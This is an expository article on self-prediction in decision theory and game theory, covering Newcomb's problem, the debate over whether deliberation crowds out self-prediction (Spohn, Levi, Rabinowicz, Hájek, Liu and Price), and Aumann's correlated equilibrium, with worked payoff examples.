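# Self-prediction and self-reference in game-theoretic models of bounded rationality

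## The basic concepts of choice and prediction in games

In decision theory and game theory, self-prediction is an agent's belief about what it will choose. Decision theory studies how a single agent should choose under uncertainty, and game theory studies choices whose results depend on what several agents do. Both fields usually assume that an agent finds the best available act and carries it out, so self-predictions add little. They start to matter when the agent doubts that its own reasoning will determine its choice, because a habit, a bias, a slip or a later change of mind may determine it instead. A self-prediction can also change which act is best.

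*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014) gives an example from baseball. Bob manages the pitching team. A runner on Alice's team may try to steal a base, and Bob can order a "pitch out", a throw that makes the runner easier to catch but puts Bob's team at some disadvantage. Two pitches remain. If Bob pitches out on the first, a second pitch out will be worth 20 units less to him. Experts have publicly advised him to pitch out, and a manager who follows the experts can blame them if things go wrong. Bob thinks there is a probability of 0.3 that he will give in to this pressure on the second pitch, whatever he then judges best. He must decide what to do on the first.

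The 0.3 is an override probability, written q. It is the probability, by the agent's own estimate, that some procedure other than its present deliberation will make its decision. A decision procedure is whatever process produces the act, such as weighing the consequences, following a habit or obeying advice.

### Options, states and expected utility

An option is an act that the agent takes itself to be able to choose now. What comes of it depends on the state of the world, which Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, describes as a list of the outside factors that bear on the decision maker's interests and lie beyond his control. An option and a state together fix an outcome. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and a credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The expected utility of an option a is the average of its possible utilities,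 weighted by the agent's credences in the states:

EU(a) = P(s₁) × u(a, s₁) + P(s₂) × u(a, s₂) + …

The formula goes wrong if the agent can influence the "states". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. Suppose he would pass with probability 0.9 if he studied and 0.4 if he did not, and that passing adds 10 to his utility while the effort of studying subtracts 2. Studying then has an expected utility of 7, and not studying has 4. The weights have to be the probabilities of the states *if* the agent does the act, and decision theorists disagree about how to interpret that "if".

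### Two standing examples

In a game, an agent is uncertain about the other players' choices, among other things. Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*, illustrates the Prisoner's Dilemma with two colleagues, Doug and Ed, who are tied for a best-worker prize. Each chooses normal or extra effort and wins only if he outworks the other. Each would give up family time to win, and would rather nobody won than the other did. Doug's payoff comes first in each cell.

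| | Ed: normal effort | Ed: extra effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Doug: normal effort** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Doug: extra effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Doug gets more from extra effort whatever Ed does: 3 rather than 2 if Ed makes a normal effort, and 1 rather than 0 if Ed makes an extra effort. Extra effort therefore strictly dominates normal effort for Doug, and the same is true for Ed. So both make an extra effort and get 1 each, although they would each get 2 if both made a normal effort.

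A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any alternative, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which everyone plays a best response to everyone else. The only Nash equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is for both players to make the extra effort.

In matching pennies, two players each show a coin; one wins if the faces match, the other if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other face, so no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which pick among options with set probabilities, whereas a pure strategy picks one outright. Suppose the matcher shows heads with probability p. Her opponent then wins with probability 1 − p by showing heads and with probability p by showing tails. If p is above one half, the opponent should show tails, but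 then the matcher should show tails too, so this p can't be part of an equilibrium. If p is below one half, the same argument applies with heads and tails swapped. In equilibrium, p must therefore be ½, and by the same reasoning the opponent must also show heads with probability ½.

At that equilibrium the matcher wins half the time whatever she does, so her own payoff gives her no reason to prefer the fifty-fifty mix to always playing heads. The mix matters because it keeps her opponent from profiting by predicting her.

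Bonanno offers several interpretations of Nash equilibrium. In one, it is a public recommendation that no player has reason to depart from if they expect the others to follow it. In another, which he calls "transparency of reason", equally rational players can retrace each other's thinking, so a player's choice is rational only if it is still best against an opponent who has worked it out. In both interpretations, an equilibrium is a fixed point, a prediction that remains correct after the players have responded to it.

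Games with several moves need two more terms. If the second player in matching pennies sees the first player's coin before showing hers, her strategy now consists of two instructions, one for heads and one for tails, and with the right pair she always wins. If the players move simultaneously, she can't tell whether the first player's coin shows heads or tails. These two positions then form a single information set, a set of positions that a player can't distinguish when choosing a move, and her strategy must give the same instruction for both.

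*Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) describes backward induction, a method for solving games in which every player sees all earlier moves. It first finds the best last move in each position, then takes those moves as given to find the best move before them, and so on back to the start. If Doug chooses first and Ed can see his choice, Ed will put in extra effort either way. Doug can then expect a payoff of 0 from normal effort and 1 from extra effort, so he puts in extra effort too.

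When the same person moves twice, backward induction relies on her predicting that she will choose the best action on her second move. Bob doesn't believe this about himself, and Gal and Pfeffer note that the method is valid for the two managers only if both behave rationally on the second pitch.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who devised it. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and is empty if it forecast that the agent would take both.

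Evidential expected utility weighs each outcome by the probability of the state conditional on the act, so it measures how good the news would be that one had done the act. Let the predictor be right 99 times in 100 whichever way the agent chooses, and let dollars stand for utility:

- Opaque box only: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

Causal expected utility counts only what the act would bring about. The contents are fixed by now and the choice can't alter them, so the agent's credence that the opaque box is full, p, is the same in both lines:

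- Opaque box only: 1,000,000p
- Both boxes: 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one for every value of p. With these sums, the evidential calculation favours the single box once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent, so the two calculations can disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure if the players are psychological twins, each of whom knows that the other thinks as he does. Suppose Doug believes that Ed will match his choice with probability c. If Doug treats his own choice as evidence about Ed's, normal effort has an expected payoff of 2c and extra effort has one of 3 − 2c, so normal effort is better when c exceeds three quarters. If he considers only what his choice causes, extra effort still dominates, because his choice doesn't affect Ed's.

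One-boxers argue that people who take one box end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of causal decision theory reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that someone who took one box would have had $1,000 more by taking both. They can grant that it would have been rational, before the prediction, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but they regard that as a separate, earlier choice.

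### Two senses of bounded rationality

Rubinstein spells out what economists assume about their "rational man". He counts two assumptions as part of the ability to optimise, that the man has unlimited ability to calculate and that he makes no mistakes. Dropping the first assumption gives a quite different kind of bounded rationality from dropping the second.

Bounded rationality in Herbert Simon's original sense drops the assumption of unlimited calculation. When he introduced the term in the 1950s, Simon wanted an account of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms really have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. Someone who bets on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize.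 An agent with limited computing power may be unable to predict its own choice because it can't finish the calculation needed to do so.

Bob is boundedly rational in the sense that he can make mistakes, and he may know what is best and still not do it. Gal and Pfeffer distinguish two strategies. The best response strategy is what the agent should do, given its beliefs about how everyone, including itself, actually makes decisions. The actually played strategy is what the agent will do according to the model, allowing for the chance that another procedure makes the decision.

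In matching pennies, a player's best response strategy can differ from her actually played strategy. Suppose the matcher shows heads out of habit with probability 0.3 and chooses deliberately the rest of the time, and both players know this. If she mixes half and half when she deliberates, she shows heads with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and her opponent can exploit this by showing tails. In equilibrium, her best response strategy corrects for the habit by choosing heads with probability 2/7 when she deliberates. Under her actually played strategy, she then shows heads with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5, which her opponent cannot exploit.

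### Three things an agent might predict about itself

An agent can ask "What will I do?" about the choice it is making now. For example, Bob might ask how likely he is to pitch out on the first pitch while still deciding about that pitch. This is a problem because his answer is supposed to come from deliberation he hasn't finished.

It can also be a question about one's own choice at another time, such as Bob's on the second pitch. Predicting that choice looks much more like predicting somebody else's. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, considers the remark that he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He takes it to mean that he is unlikely to find himself in a situation where wearing shorts would be best, such as a warm spell or an offer of 1,000 marks for doing it. This paraphrase suits a person who trusts his later judgement.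 It doesn't suit Bob, who assigns 0.3 to pitching out because he expects to do it under pressure, whether or not it is best.

The third object is the output of a program. If an agent's decision procedure is a program, anyone with the code and enough time can try to compute its output for a given input, including a rival, a predictor or the agent itself. But a program that tries to find its own output by running a full copy of itself never finishes, because each copy starts another. An outside observer who runs the code once does not have this problem.

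People easily confuse making a present choice, preparing for a later one, and modelling a decision procedure, partly because Newcomb's problem contains all three. The agent at the boxes is choosing now, the earlier self who might have cultivated a disposition was concerned with a later choice, and the predictor may have made its forecast by working through the agent's decision procedure. Advice that is sound for the earlier self doesn't automatically apply to the agent at the boxes.

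### Why the choice itself gets no probability

In the standard model, an agent has credences about the weather, the other players and the results of each option, but not about which option it will take. Spohn made this convention into an explicit principle that a decision model must not contain the agent's probabilities for the acts it is choosing among.

His main argument is that such probabilities would play no role in the decision. The agent chooses the act it likes best, and how much it likes an act depends on what it expects to follow and how much it wants that. The probability of doing the act doesn't enter this calculation, so nobody could infer it from the agent's choices or preferences. Bets don't reveal it either. Credences normally show up in the odds at which a person will accept a small bet, but someone who can bet on their own act can simply do it and collect, so they will accept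 if the winnings are enough to make that act their favourite. Spohn (2007), in *The Core of Free Will*, distinguishes the agent's question, "What shall I do?", from the observer's question, "What will he do?", and argues that only the observer's calls for a probability.

The principle applies to more than the acts themselves. The student in the earlier example would pass with probability 0.9 if he studied and 0.4 if he didn't. If he also has an overall credence of 0.65 that he will pass, his credence that he will study must be (0.65 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.5. So Spohn bans unconditional probabilities for anything that depends probabilistically on the act. He prefers Peter Fishburn's model, which has a separate set of probabilities for each act and never merges them. Richard Jeffrey's model, the best-known exception, treats acts like any other events and gives them probabilities. Isaac Levi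 also objected to this, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz have defended it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*.

Newcomb's problem shows how hard it is to keep the ban on self-prediction. The causal calculation used p, the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, a p of 0.5 implies that the agent has a credence of 0.5 that they will take only the opaque box. In Newcomb's problem p cancels out, so it does not affect which option is best, but in other problems the best option changes with p.

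Spohn's principle applies only to acts that the model treats as completely under the agent's control. Walking across town counts as an act if the model ignores possible hindrances. If the model includes them, the agent can have credences about whether he will complete the walk. Bob's second pitch is like the walk with hindrances. When he plans the first pitch, the second is an uncertain event, so his credence of 0.3 does not violate the principle. If the pressure could also take over the decision he is making now, he would fully control only the verdict of his deliberation. Under the principle, he would not be allowed a credence about that verdict, but he could have one about whether he will actually pitch out.

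## Can an agent assign probabilities to its own options?

Spohn's ban on credences about one's own options began a dispute that continues among philosophers. Isaac Levi came to share Spohn's view and summarized it as "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that an agent deciding whether to do something should not also estimate how likely it is to do it. Other people may make that estimate, and nearly everyone in the debate lets the agent estimate the probabilities of its own choices at other times. The disagreement is about the agent's credences in its present options while it deliberates.

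### Weak and strong versions

*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes two theses. Under the weak thesis, a deliberating agent gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1. Under the strong thesis, it gives them no probabilities at all. If a diner is choosing between red and white wine, both theses rule out her being certain that she will have the red, but only the strong thesis rules out her thinking it 70 per cent likely. Both allow conditional probabilities, so she may still think that she would probably have the red if the waiter recommended it.

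Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, more or less accepts the strong thesis but revises the weak one. He points out that the diner can be certain she will choose one wine or the other, so at least one prediction about her choice has probability 1. He also distinguishes having probability 0 from being ruled out. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, there is probability 0 that the share of heads will not settle at one half, but a person can accept this and still think it possible. Levi's weak thesis requires only that every option be a "serious possibility", meaning consistent with everything the agent is certain of. His strong thesis also covers groups of options. With three wines on the list, the diner should not have any credence, even 0, that she will choose one of the first two.

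Levi and Rabinowicz also disagree about what is wrong with an agent that breaks the rule. Rabinowicz takes Levi and Spohn to be arguing that such an agent contradicts itself. Levi denies this. In his view, an agent can consistently have credences about its own options, but it shouldn't use them as credences are normally used, to work out expected values and fair odds. He calls a credence without those uses a "useless epiphenomenon".

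### A bet on one's own choice

The usual way to measure a credence is to find a betting rate. If someone would pay at most 90 for a bet that returns 200 if it rains, her betting rate for rain is 90/200, and her credence in rain is presumably 0.45.

Suppose the diner values red wine at 10 and white at 8, in the same units as money. Before she orders, a friend offers her a bet that returns 5 if she has the white. If she buys the bet at price C and has the white, she ends up with 8 + 5 − C. If she refuses the bet, she will have the red and end up with 10, so the bet is worth buying at any price below 3. If the bet instead returned 5 for having the red, buying it and having the red would leave her with 15 − C, which is better than 10 at any price below 5.

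| Bet | With the bet, at price C | Without it | Worth taking | Betting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 5 if she has white | 13 − C | 10 | below 3 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Returns 5 if she has red | 15 − C | 10 | below 5 | 5/5 = 1 |

She will have exactly one of the two wines, so her probabilities for them should add up to 1, but these rates add up to 1.6. The rate for white also changes with the size of the bet. If the bet returned 10, she would pay up to 8 for it, a rate of 0.8. If it returned 2, she would pay nothing. Her decision depends only on whether her net gain from the bet is more than 2, the difference in value between the wines. As Spohn points out, people bet on their own acts according to the winnings, whatever the odds.

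At a fair price, she should also be as willing to sell the bet as to buy it. But she would sell the bet on white at any price above 0, because she can keep the money and drink the red. She would gladly buy or sell at any price between 0 and 3, so the bet has no single fair price.

This could mean that the diner has no credences about her order, or only that bets can't measure them. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues for the second interpretation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, because he would lie awake trying. A bet that affects whether an event happens is a poor measure of how likely the event was without the bet. The diner's bets affect her order in the same way, since she would order red if nobody offered her a bet and white if she had bought the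 bet on white. Her rates of 0.6 and 1 belong to two different situations, so they don't show that her credences are incoherent in either.

Someone who defines credences by bets cannot give Hájek's answer. Frank Ramsey did roughly this in 1926, when he treated an agent's credences as whatever best accounts for its choices among gambles. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) shows that the strong thesis holds in Ramsey's system. A gamble on a present choice only adds a fixed sum to one of the options, so the agent's response reveals its preferences but not its expectations. The paper also shows that the system is easy to extend. If the agent carried a phone that forecast its choices, a theorist could count the phone's estimates as credences wherever Ramsey's method supplies none. The betting example therefore rules out credences about options only if one accepts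 Ramsey's definition of a credence.

Rabinowicz looks for a bet that wouldn't affect the agent's choice. Suppose the diner promises to trade a bet on red at a stated price, but has no idea whether she will have to buy or sell it. The promise then gives her no new reason to order either wine. If her credence in red is 0.7, a bet that returns 5 is worth 3.5 to her. At a price of 3, she would gain 0.5 on average as the buyer and lose 0.5 as the seller. A cautious agent, who judges each choice by its worst expected result, would accept the promise only at 3.5, and dividing that price by 5 gives her credence of 0.7. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so ignorant about which side of a bet they will be on, and that under Levi's own rule for choosing in ignorance the diner should refuse the promise. The test is hardly practical, but it gives a credence about a present option some connection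 with betting.

### Levi's argument that principles of choice would have nothing to rule out

Levi's own argument uses only the bet on the better option. Applied to the diner, it has five steps:

1. Suppose that she has credences about her order and that they equal her fair betting rates.
2. When her friend offers her a bet on red, she has four options, since she can order either wine with or without the bet. Ordering red with the bet is at least as good as anything else until the price reaches the full 5, so her betting rate for red is 1.
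3. By the first step, she is then certain that she will order red.
4. By the weak thesis, white is no longer available to her, because she is certain she won't order it.
5. Her available options are now the same as her admissible options, meaning those that the principles of rational choice permit.

The argument also holds for ties. If two wines are equally good and a third is worse, her rate for a bet on "one of the best two" is 1, and the third is no longer available to her. But principles of choice are supposed to narrow down the available options, and they would have nothing to rule out if only admissible options were ever available. Levi calls this "death to any non trivial account of rational choice", though he doesn't call it a contradiction. He avoids it by rejecting the supposition in the first step.

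Rabinowicz objects to the second step. Someone can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but she won't be willing to accelerate if she doubts that she will change lanes. Suppose the diner thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that she would order red after buying the bet. The bet alone is then worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to her, so her betting rate is 0.9. Her rate is 1 only if buying the bet and ordering red are a single option.

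Levi replies that Rabinowicz has described a different situation. If the diner is choosing her wine now, then buying the bet and ordering red is one of her options. An agent must be certain that it will carry out an option if it chooses it, so she can't have a 10 per cent doubt. If she does have that doubt, she can't choose the wine now, and her only decision is whether to buy the bet. Levi allows her a credence of 0.9 in that case, because she isn't deliberating about the wine and so the credence can't interfere.

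This defends the second step but not the first. Levi says he always meant the argument to hold only if credences and betting rates are the same. The bet on white shows that they can't be the same for present options. If the diner is certain to order red, her credence in white must be 0, yet her betting rate for white is 0.6. Rabinowicz accepts that her credences and betting rates can't match here, but he concludes only that credences differ from betting rates in such cases. Levi concludes that she should do without the credences, which follows only if credences that don't match betting rates are worthless.

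Hájek thinks the argument has other flaws. An agent may be certain that it will choose rationally without knowing which option it will choose, because it hasn't finished deliberating. Until it has, the bad options remain serious possibilities. A perfectly rational agent might see the answer at once, but it would have no need to deliberate. Hájek also separates two meanings of "available". A diner who is certain that she won't order white is still able to order it, and comparing the wines can confirm that she is right not to. Finally, he denies that rational agents must be certain of their own rationality, since their evidence seldom justifies that certainty.

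The case of Bob, the baseball manager, raises a further difficulty for Levi's requirement that agents be certain of carrying out their options, if the pressure on Bob can take over his current decision. Not pitching out is then no longer one of his options in Levi's sense, because he can only decide against pitching out and hope that the decision holds. If he assigns a probability of 0.3 to the pressure taking over, but has no credence about what he will decide, his credence that he will pitch out has no single value. It could be as low as 0.3, if he is going to decide against it, or as high as 1, if he is going to decide for it.

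### Whether credences about options are any use

Spohn's other argument, which does not rely on bets, is that an agent's credences about her options play no role in her decision. For example, the diner compares 10 with 8 whether she thinks she is 20 or 90 per cent likely to order red.

Rabinowicz replies that even if such a credence is useless, that is no reason to lose it. If the diner had good evidence yesterday that she would order red tonight, she still has that evidence when she opens the wine list. He also thinks the credence could be useful. She might save time by not thinking hard about wines that look unattractive and that she is unlikely to choose. And in some decisions, an agent's growing inclination towards an option is evidence about the state of the world, which changes how good the option looks. Spohn answered, in a comment that Rabinowicz reports, that these two uses belong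 to a theory of the process of deliberation, which decision theory is not.

Hájek finds more uses, mostly in game theory:

- In a correlated equilibrium, players choose their acts in response to signals, and the standard account, which goes back to Robert Aumann, gives each player probabilities for their own acts.
- In a trembling-hand equilibrium, players allow for a tiny probability that someone will slip and make an unintended move, and each player's own slips are included.
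- Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a series of changes in the agent's credences about its options. The agent raises its credence in any option that is better than its present average prospect, and repeats this until it is almost certain of one option.
- Frank Arntzenius adapts Skyrms's model so that deliberation can also end with the credences balanced between several options.

These uses don't all count equally against Spohn. A tremble is a failure to carry out a choice, and Spohn already allows credences about hindrances. In Skyrms's model, a diner who values red at 10 and white at 8, and starts with even credences, has an average prospect of 9. Red is better than that and white is worse, so her credence in red rises towards 1. She could have reached the same answer by comparing 10 with 8. Her credences would make a difference only if the value of a wine depended on how likely she was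 to order it.

Newcomb's problem can involve this kind of dependence, and Levi's response is to deny that it is a proper decision problem. Suppose the agent's evidence about the predictor is that 99 per cent of people do what it forecasts, whichever forecast it makes. The agent wants to know the reverse, which is how likely the opaque box is to be full if she takes only that box. To work this out, she needs her prior credence p that the box is full:

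P(full, given that she takes one box) = 0.99p / (0.99p + 0.01(1 − p))

If p is 0.5, the answer is 0.99. If p is 0.01, the answer is only 0.5. But the denominator is her credence that she will take one box, which is 0.5 in the first case and about 0.02 in the second, so she can't calculate the answer without predicting her own choice. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem can't be used to decide between causal and evidential decision theory.

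His objection depends on the form of the evidence. If the agent knows the predictor's success rate separately for people who took one box and for people who took both, she can calculate evidential expected utility without p. Rabinowicz notes more generally that an evidential theory needs only the probabilities of consequences given acts. Levi accepts theories of that kind. He criticizes Jeffrey's version, which also assigns probabilities to the acts themselves, and causal decision theory where it disagrees with its rivals.

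### The cost of going without

The strong thesis has awkward consequences even if credences about options serve no purpose. According to Hájek, an agent would lose its credences when it began to deliberate and regain them when it finished, without new evidence to explain either change. It would also lose its credences about whatever depends on the choice, just as Spohn's ban removed the student's credence that he would pass. It could even lose credences about other people's choices. Hájek imagines that he knows all about two people's decisions, and knows that he is one of the two, but not which. To be sure of obeying the thesis, he would have to give up his credences about both decisions.

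Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. Suppose Miss Marple was 75 per cent sure before lunch that the butler did it. She found new evidence over lunch, and now she is walking in the garden thinking it through. Reporting that she is 75 per cent sure would be misleading, and she doesn't have a new figure yet. If she believes that the butler will strike again if he is guilty, her credence that he will strike again is unsettled too. Anyone who takes time to think has gaps that open, spread to related credences and close when they reach a conclusion, so Hájek can't reject the strong thesis merely because it implies some gaps.

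The comparison doesn't show that a deliberating agent must have a gap. Marple could keep her 75 per cent as a provisional figure, and the diner could keep her 70 per cent for red. Liu and Price accept this, and think the question of whether a figure that no longer guides anyone is still a credence is largely one of terminology. They think what it is to make a decision gives a better reason for the thesis.

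### Control over an act and evidence about it

Many philosophers suspect that an agent who predicts its own choice stops treating the choice as its own. Hájek mocks this as a vague appeal to free will, and asks why it wouldn't apply equally to onlookers, who can predict a person's choice without denying that the person is free. Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and prediction*, objects that he has missed the best version of this view, partly because his examples are too easy, since little is at stake in predicting which wine one will order.

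Vavova borrows an example from Berislav Marušić, in which a person is considering running a marathon but has kept only about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes that she will stick to the training, she ignores her evidence, but she can hardly make a sincere resolution without believing it. Vavova compares her with a person who will certainly do the training but has only a 30 per cent chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both runners. But the first runner would be mistaken to think of her 30 per cent as the second does, because sticking to the training is up to her and winning the lottery is not.

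Vavova concludes that deliberation "complicates" prediction but does not eliminate it. The runner should still use her record, for example to see that she needs a training partner, just as a smoker who knows how often people fail to quit should avoid trying alone in a stressful month. She leaves open how the runner's credence should differ from the lottery entrant's. One of her suggestions is that it should be higher than 30 per cent even though the objective chance is 30 per cent. This would break a widely accepted rule that credences should match known chances.

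The marathon is a difficult case for Hájek, but it isn't clearly an instance of the crowding-out thesis. The runner's 30 per cent estimate is mostly about whether she will get out of bed on cold mornings months from now. Levi allows predictions about later choices, so on his view she could keep that estimate while deciding whether to sign up.

Philosophers often discuss self-prediction through cases in which people expect to fail. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, mentions Professor Procrastinate, who has good reason to write a review but predicts that he won't, because he always puts things off. She proposes starting from "happy cases", in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do, and using them to find out what has gone wrong in the unhappy ones. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) defends a limited role for predictions like the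 professor's in deciding what to do. It holds that the arguments against using them don't justify a complete ban, but that what a fully rational and strong-willed person ought to do still has some authority over people who fall short.

Liu and Price look for the valid core of the thesis in choices that the agent is making now. They start from Richard Moran's observation about belief. Someone who wants to know whether she believed yesterday that it would rain has to search her memory, but to know whether she believes that it is raining now, she looks out of the window. She answers a question about her own mind by answering a question about the weather, which philosophers call transparency. Moran holds that the same is true of action. A person who asks herself what she is going to do now normally finds the answer by considering what she has most reason to do.

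Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the owner asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. The first question calls for a decision and the second for a forecast. After a week of wrong forecasts, the owner sarcastically asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it today. The guest can't treat the second question as separate, because he answers it by answering the first. A phone in his pocket could forecast his order, but it isn't responsible for the decision, so in Liu and Price's sense it isn't part of the agent.

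In their view, only a narrower rule holds. While an agent is deliberating, it can't base a credence about its choice on evidence about itself, but it can have a credence that comes from the deliberation, such as a growing confidence that it will have the toast because toast seems the better breakfast. Transparency explains well why a forecast doesn't help the guest decide, but it is less clear why he can't have one in the background. Hájek points out that people have many credences they aren't attending to, and that groups deliberate and have credences without having inner points of view to switch between. Huw Price has suggested elsewhere that an agent's credences about its options are "muted" during deliberation, but Hájek responds that muted credences are still credences.

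James Joyce seems to agree with Hájek. In a 2002 reply to Levi, which Liu and Price discuss at length, he argued that agents need beliefs about their own decisions. To see an act as under her control, an agent must think that deciding on it would bring it about. Joyce also treats the decision itself as a kind of belief, "I have decided to do this", which grows stronger as the act comes to look better than the alternatives. Strengthening a belief for that reason would normally be wishful thinking, but it is legitimate here because the belief makes itself true, so the agent acquires evidence for it by adopting it. While deliberating, she may therefore ignore any earlier evidence about what she was likely to do.

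Joyce agrees with Levi that nobody should reason "I am likely to do this, so I should do it". He calls such reasoning "always fallacious", which may be too strong. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a man who enjoys doing the opposite of what anyone predicts, and for him a prediction does seem to be a reason to act. Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi differ mainly in their vocabulary. Ramsey and Levi would use "intention" for what Joyce calls a self-fulfilling belief, and all three deny that earlier evidence has to constrain it.

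Hájek and Levi disagree about more than words, because Hájek thinks that earlier evidence counts. A person knows how she has chosen in the past, and she can notice a slight inclination that nobody else can see. If onlookers can predict her choice with less evidence than she has, Hájek sees no reason why she can't predict it too.

Ramsey held that a person's present choice can be evidence about the past for other people, and for her later, but not for her while she is making it. On that view, onlookers who see someone take one box in Newcomb's problem have evidence about what the predictor found in her, and she will have the same evidence tomorrow, but she can't use it in deciding. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. He argues that a deliberating agent can create evidence about her act that outweighs any earlier correlation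 between such acts and the state of the world. Hájek is willing to agree with Joyce that a person's volition can outweigh what onlookers know about her, but he counts the volition as evidence about what she will do, and so as a further reason for her to have a credence about it. For Ramsey, her control over the act excludes this, because she can make it true or false that she takes one box and is not trying to discover whether she will.

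## What players know about their own strategies

Correlated equilibrium, the first item on Hájek's list of uses for credences about one's own options, is a concept from epistemic game theory. This field adds what the players know and believe about each other to the description of a game. The field's usual models break Levi's and Spohn's rules by including a prior probability for each player's own act and by making each player certain of her act once she has her information.

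### States, partitions and priors

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, set out a model with these parts:

- **States.** Each state settles everything that any player could be uncertain about, including which act every player chooses.
- **Information partitions.** Each player has a partition, which sorts the states into groups. She knows which group contains the true state, but she can't tell the states within a group apart.
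- **Priors.** A prior gives each state a probability before the player learns anything. When she learns which group she is in, she rules out all other states and scales up the probabilities of those that remain.
- **Knowledge of one's own act.** A player does the same thing at every state in a group, so she always knows what she is doing. Aumann calls this a "modest assumption".

A player is rational at a state if, given her information, no other act has a higher expected payoff.

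The game of chicken illustrates how the parts work together. Ruth and Carl are driving towards each other, and each can either be cautious and swerve or be bold and drive on. In each pair of payoffs, Ruth's is listed first.

| | Carl: cautious | Carl: bold |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth: cautious** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Ruth: bold** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the model has three states, one for each outcome except the crash, and each has a prior probability of 1/3. Ruth is cautious in two of them, so the prior probability that she acts cautiously is 2/3. One can imagine a mediator who picks a state at random and privately tells each driver only their own action in that state.

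If the mediator tells Ruth to be cautious, she knows that Carl is equally likely to be cautious or bold. She can expect (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from caution and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from boldness, so she should follow the advice. If the mediator tells her to be bold, she knows that Carl has been told to be cautious, so boldness gives her 7 and caution would give her 6. The same reasoning applies to Carl. Before the mediator speaks, each can therefore expect (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

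This is a correlated equilibrium because no player who knows only her own part has a reason to depart from it if the others follow theirs. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, a player learns nothing about the others' parts from her own. Chicken has two Nash equilibria in which one driver is bold and the other cautious, and a mixed one in which each driver is cautious with probability 2/3 and expects a payoff of about 4.67. With the mediator, each driver is still cautious with probability 2/3, but the 1/9 chance of a crash is removed.

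Aumann's main theorem needs no mediator. If the players have the same prior and are rational at every state, the probabilities of their combined acts form a correlated equilibrium. This follows because, within each group of states, a player's act is already the best she can do with her information. A policy of swapping it for another act can't help her in any group, so it can't help her on average, as the definition of correlated equilibrium requires.

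In this model, a mixed strategy describes other players' uncertainty about a definite choice, so players don't need to randomize. In matching pennies, for example, each player knows which face she will show, but her opponent gives each face a probability of one half, and she knows that he does.

### What the probability of one's own act is for

The prior probability of 2/3 that Ruth is cautious doesn't affect her own decision. Suppose it were r instead, while her beliefs about Carl, given each of her acts, stayed the same. The three states would then have probabilities r/2, r/2 and 1 − r. Ruth would still compare 4 with 3.5 when she is cautious and 7 with 6 when she is bold, whatever the value of r.

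For Carl, however, r matters. If he is told to be cautious, his credence that Ruth is cautious too is

(r/2) / (r/2 + 1 − r) = r / (2 − r)

With r at 2/3, this is one half. With r at 0.9, it is about 0.82, and Carl can expect about 5.3 from caution and 5.7 from boldness, so he would ignore the advice. He follows it only if r is at most 0.8.

This agrees with how Aumann explains the prior. He says that when Ruth uses her own choice to estimate Carl's, she is really using the information that led her to it, which here is the mediator's message. Her own act is in the model mainly so that she can estimate what Carl believes about her. Carl hasn't heard her message, so she has to look at the situation as "an outside observer" would and include states that she knows to be false. Aumann also denies that fixing an act at each state limits anyone's freedom, because it only reflects that other people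 don't know what the player will want to do.

Liu (2013), in *Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games with Indeterminate Probabilities*, objects that this departs from Leonard Savage's decision theory, which Aumann assumes his players follow. In Savage's theory, an act is a rule that assigns a consequence to each state, and only the states have probabilities. Like Spohn's model, it doesn't use probabilities of the agent's own acts. Liu adds a version of the betting argument and concludes that a prior over Aumann's states can't belong to the players. He assigns it to the theorist and gives each player only "local" probabilities for what the others will do.

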